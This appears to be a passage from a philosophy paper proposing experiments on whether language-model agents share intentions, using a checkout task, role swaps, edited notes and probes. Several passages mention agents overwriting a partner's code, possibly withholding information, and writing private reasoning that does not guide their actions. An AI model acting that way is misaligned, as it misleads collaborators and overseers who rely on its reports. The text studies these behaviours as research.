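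The lighter account may require too little. *From Team Reasoning to Shared Intention*, a set of lecture slides, suggests a possible counterexample in which each person doubts that the other meets all the conditions but does her part anyway, perhaps to look like a good team player. On that account they would share an intention, although each could reasonably deny it. The slides leave open whether the case is possible.

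The objection that Bratman asks too much has less force for language-model agents. The informed negotiators in the experiment by Cosentino and colleagues could state a partner's priorities accurately, which most toddlers could not do. But they had trouble using that knowledge, so in this respect current agents and children fail in nearly opposite ways.

The checkout experiment could also help distinguish the two accounts. When B switches to cents, the best combination of actions for the team changes, so an agent that reasons as Pacherie describes should also revise its plan. But if rewriting B's code is the quickest way to a working checkout, Pacherie's conditions do not clearly forbid it, while Bratman's do, at least if B still intends to print the invoice its own way.

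### Withdrawal, help, new roles and new partners

Comparing an unable partner with an unwilling one would also be a good test of persistence interdependence. Halfway through the work, B could write either "I have lost access to the repository" or "I have decided not to continue". B stops in both cases, but its intention ends only in the second. An agent whose intention depends on B's should wait, help or pass on files in the first case. In the second, it should ask B to reconsider, or give up the joint plan and perhaps plan to work alone. An agent that responds the same way to both messages is reacting to the missing work, not to B's intention.

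The experimenter could test for helping by letting one agent succeed early. *Collaborative partner or social tool* describes a study in which three-year-olds kept working until their partners had also received a reward, even when their own came first by accident. Chimpanzees in a similar situation did not remain committed once they had their reward. For AI agents, the harness could accept A's part and confirm that A's score is final while B is still stuck. Helping should use up some of A's remaining steps, such as a tenth or a third, whereas sending information carried no penalty in the experiment by Yadav and colleagues. If A is willing to give up steps to help B, but fewer when the experimenter removes the common end, that would be good evidence of commitment to J.

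Role exchange tests whether an agent has followed its partner's part as well as its own. In the 2006 study, children who had pushed up the elevator in one session took out the toy in the other. Most managed both roles, but with the double tube only 11 of the 32 caught the block. About half of the others wanted to throw it instead, and the rest showed no interest, so an agent that fails to exchange roles may still understand them. Two of the three chimpanzees also managed both roles in their version of the elevator task.

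The harness could also have A and B swap parts without writing handover notes. The right comparison is a new agent that receives the same files. If A has kept track of B's plan, it should continue that plan sooner and with fewer reversals than the new agent. But A could know B's plan without caring about it, so this test is informative mainly when combined with the test of help.

Finally, the experimenter could replace B with a different model and tell A. The newcomer would take over B's code but would not know what A and B had agreed. If A relies on its partner's intentions, it should find out whether the newcomer has taken on J and accepts the agreement about euros and cents, whereas if A relies only on the files B left, it has no need to ask. Using a different model also stops A from succeeding just because its partner has the same habits. Butterfill's analysis suggests why such tests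 are useful. People who regularly meet for lunch can coordinate by routine, but they generally have to think about each other's intentions when the aims are new or the partner is unfamiliar.

### Evidence from inside the agent

Many agents write private notes or reasoning before they act, and an experiment could compare these with what the agents tell their partners. Private text can reveal an aim that an agent hides from its partner, such as the minimum bonus that the job candidate in *PieArena* kept to itself.

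But findings from 2025 and 2026 give reason to doubt written reasoning as evidence, because an agent can write about a partner's plan without that plan guiding what it does. Agents in Riedl's guessing game wrote about complementing their partners without clearly performing better as a result. In the Stanford game, the proposer who spoiled an agreed order had just referred to the discussion in its reasoning.

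An agent's notes are also hard to interpret when they don't mention a plan to exploit its partner. If o3-mini withheld information in the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, its notes left that out. If it didn't, which seems more likely, the notes were a better guide than the scores. An explicit plan to exploit a partner is therefore fairly strong evidence against an intention to mesh, but the lack of one is only weak evidence for that intention.

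The experimenter can test a note in the same way as a message. Suppose A writes, "B now expects cents, so I'll convert the total." In one copy of the run, the experimenter changes "cents" to "euros" in B's original message and then in A's note, and removes the conversion from the note. If A still converts the total, the note was not guiding its work. If A's code follows the note, then the note has at least part of the role that the functional reading requires of an intention. Changing only the note would instead test what A does when its notes and B's message disagree.

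Researchers could also examine a model's internal activity with a probe, a small program trained to predict something from that activity. A probe might predict from A's activity whether B intends to use cents or euros. Lowe and colleagues trained similar probes on their game-playing agents to predict an opponent's action. The probes were about equally accurate with and without the opponent's message, because the payoffs already provided most of the information the message could.

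Those networks were tiny by today's standards, but the comparison applies to larger models too. If the task description makes it obvious that B will choose cents, a probe may find "cents" in A's activity before B has announced anything. B's choice should therefore be random, and the probe should fail before the announcement and succeed after it. Success would show that A has information about B's plan. To find out whether A uses it, the experimenter would have to alter that part of A's activity and see whether A's code changes. Outside researchers can do this only with models whose internals they can access, which excludes many of the leading ones.

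### Which results would count

The best evidence for shared intention would be a combination of results from one pair of agents. Each would revise its subplan when only J is at stake, and much less often without the common end, usually by adapting or negotiating rather than overwriting. Each would distinguish a partner who can't continue from one who won't, and would give something up to help even after its own reward was secure. The agents should also do all this with an unfamiliar model. Each result alone has a plausible rival explanation, but that explanation may not account for the others. For example, a habit of fixing faults would not explain why an agent asks a new partner whether an old agreement still holds.

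The clearest evidence against shared intention would be an agent that has the common goal, reads about the cents, can explain when asked that the invoice will be wrong, and still does nothing unless the error harms its own task. An agent that always repairs the checkout by replacing its partner's work would also fail, because it would be committed to the result but not to reaching it together. Failing to exchange roles, or carrying on alone after a partner leaves, would be much weaker evidence, because people who share an intention may do the same.

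Some philosophical disputes would remain even if every result were favourable. Gold and Sugden would still want to know whether the agents had reasoned as a team, and experiments with disguised games and edited notes could provide some evidence about that. But no behaviour could settle whether a state that does everything an intention does is an intention. Someone who accepts the functional reading needs only to establish that the agents' plans play the right role, but a follower of Anscombe rejects that standard, and more evidence of this kind would give her no reason to accept it.
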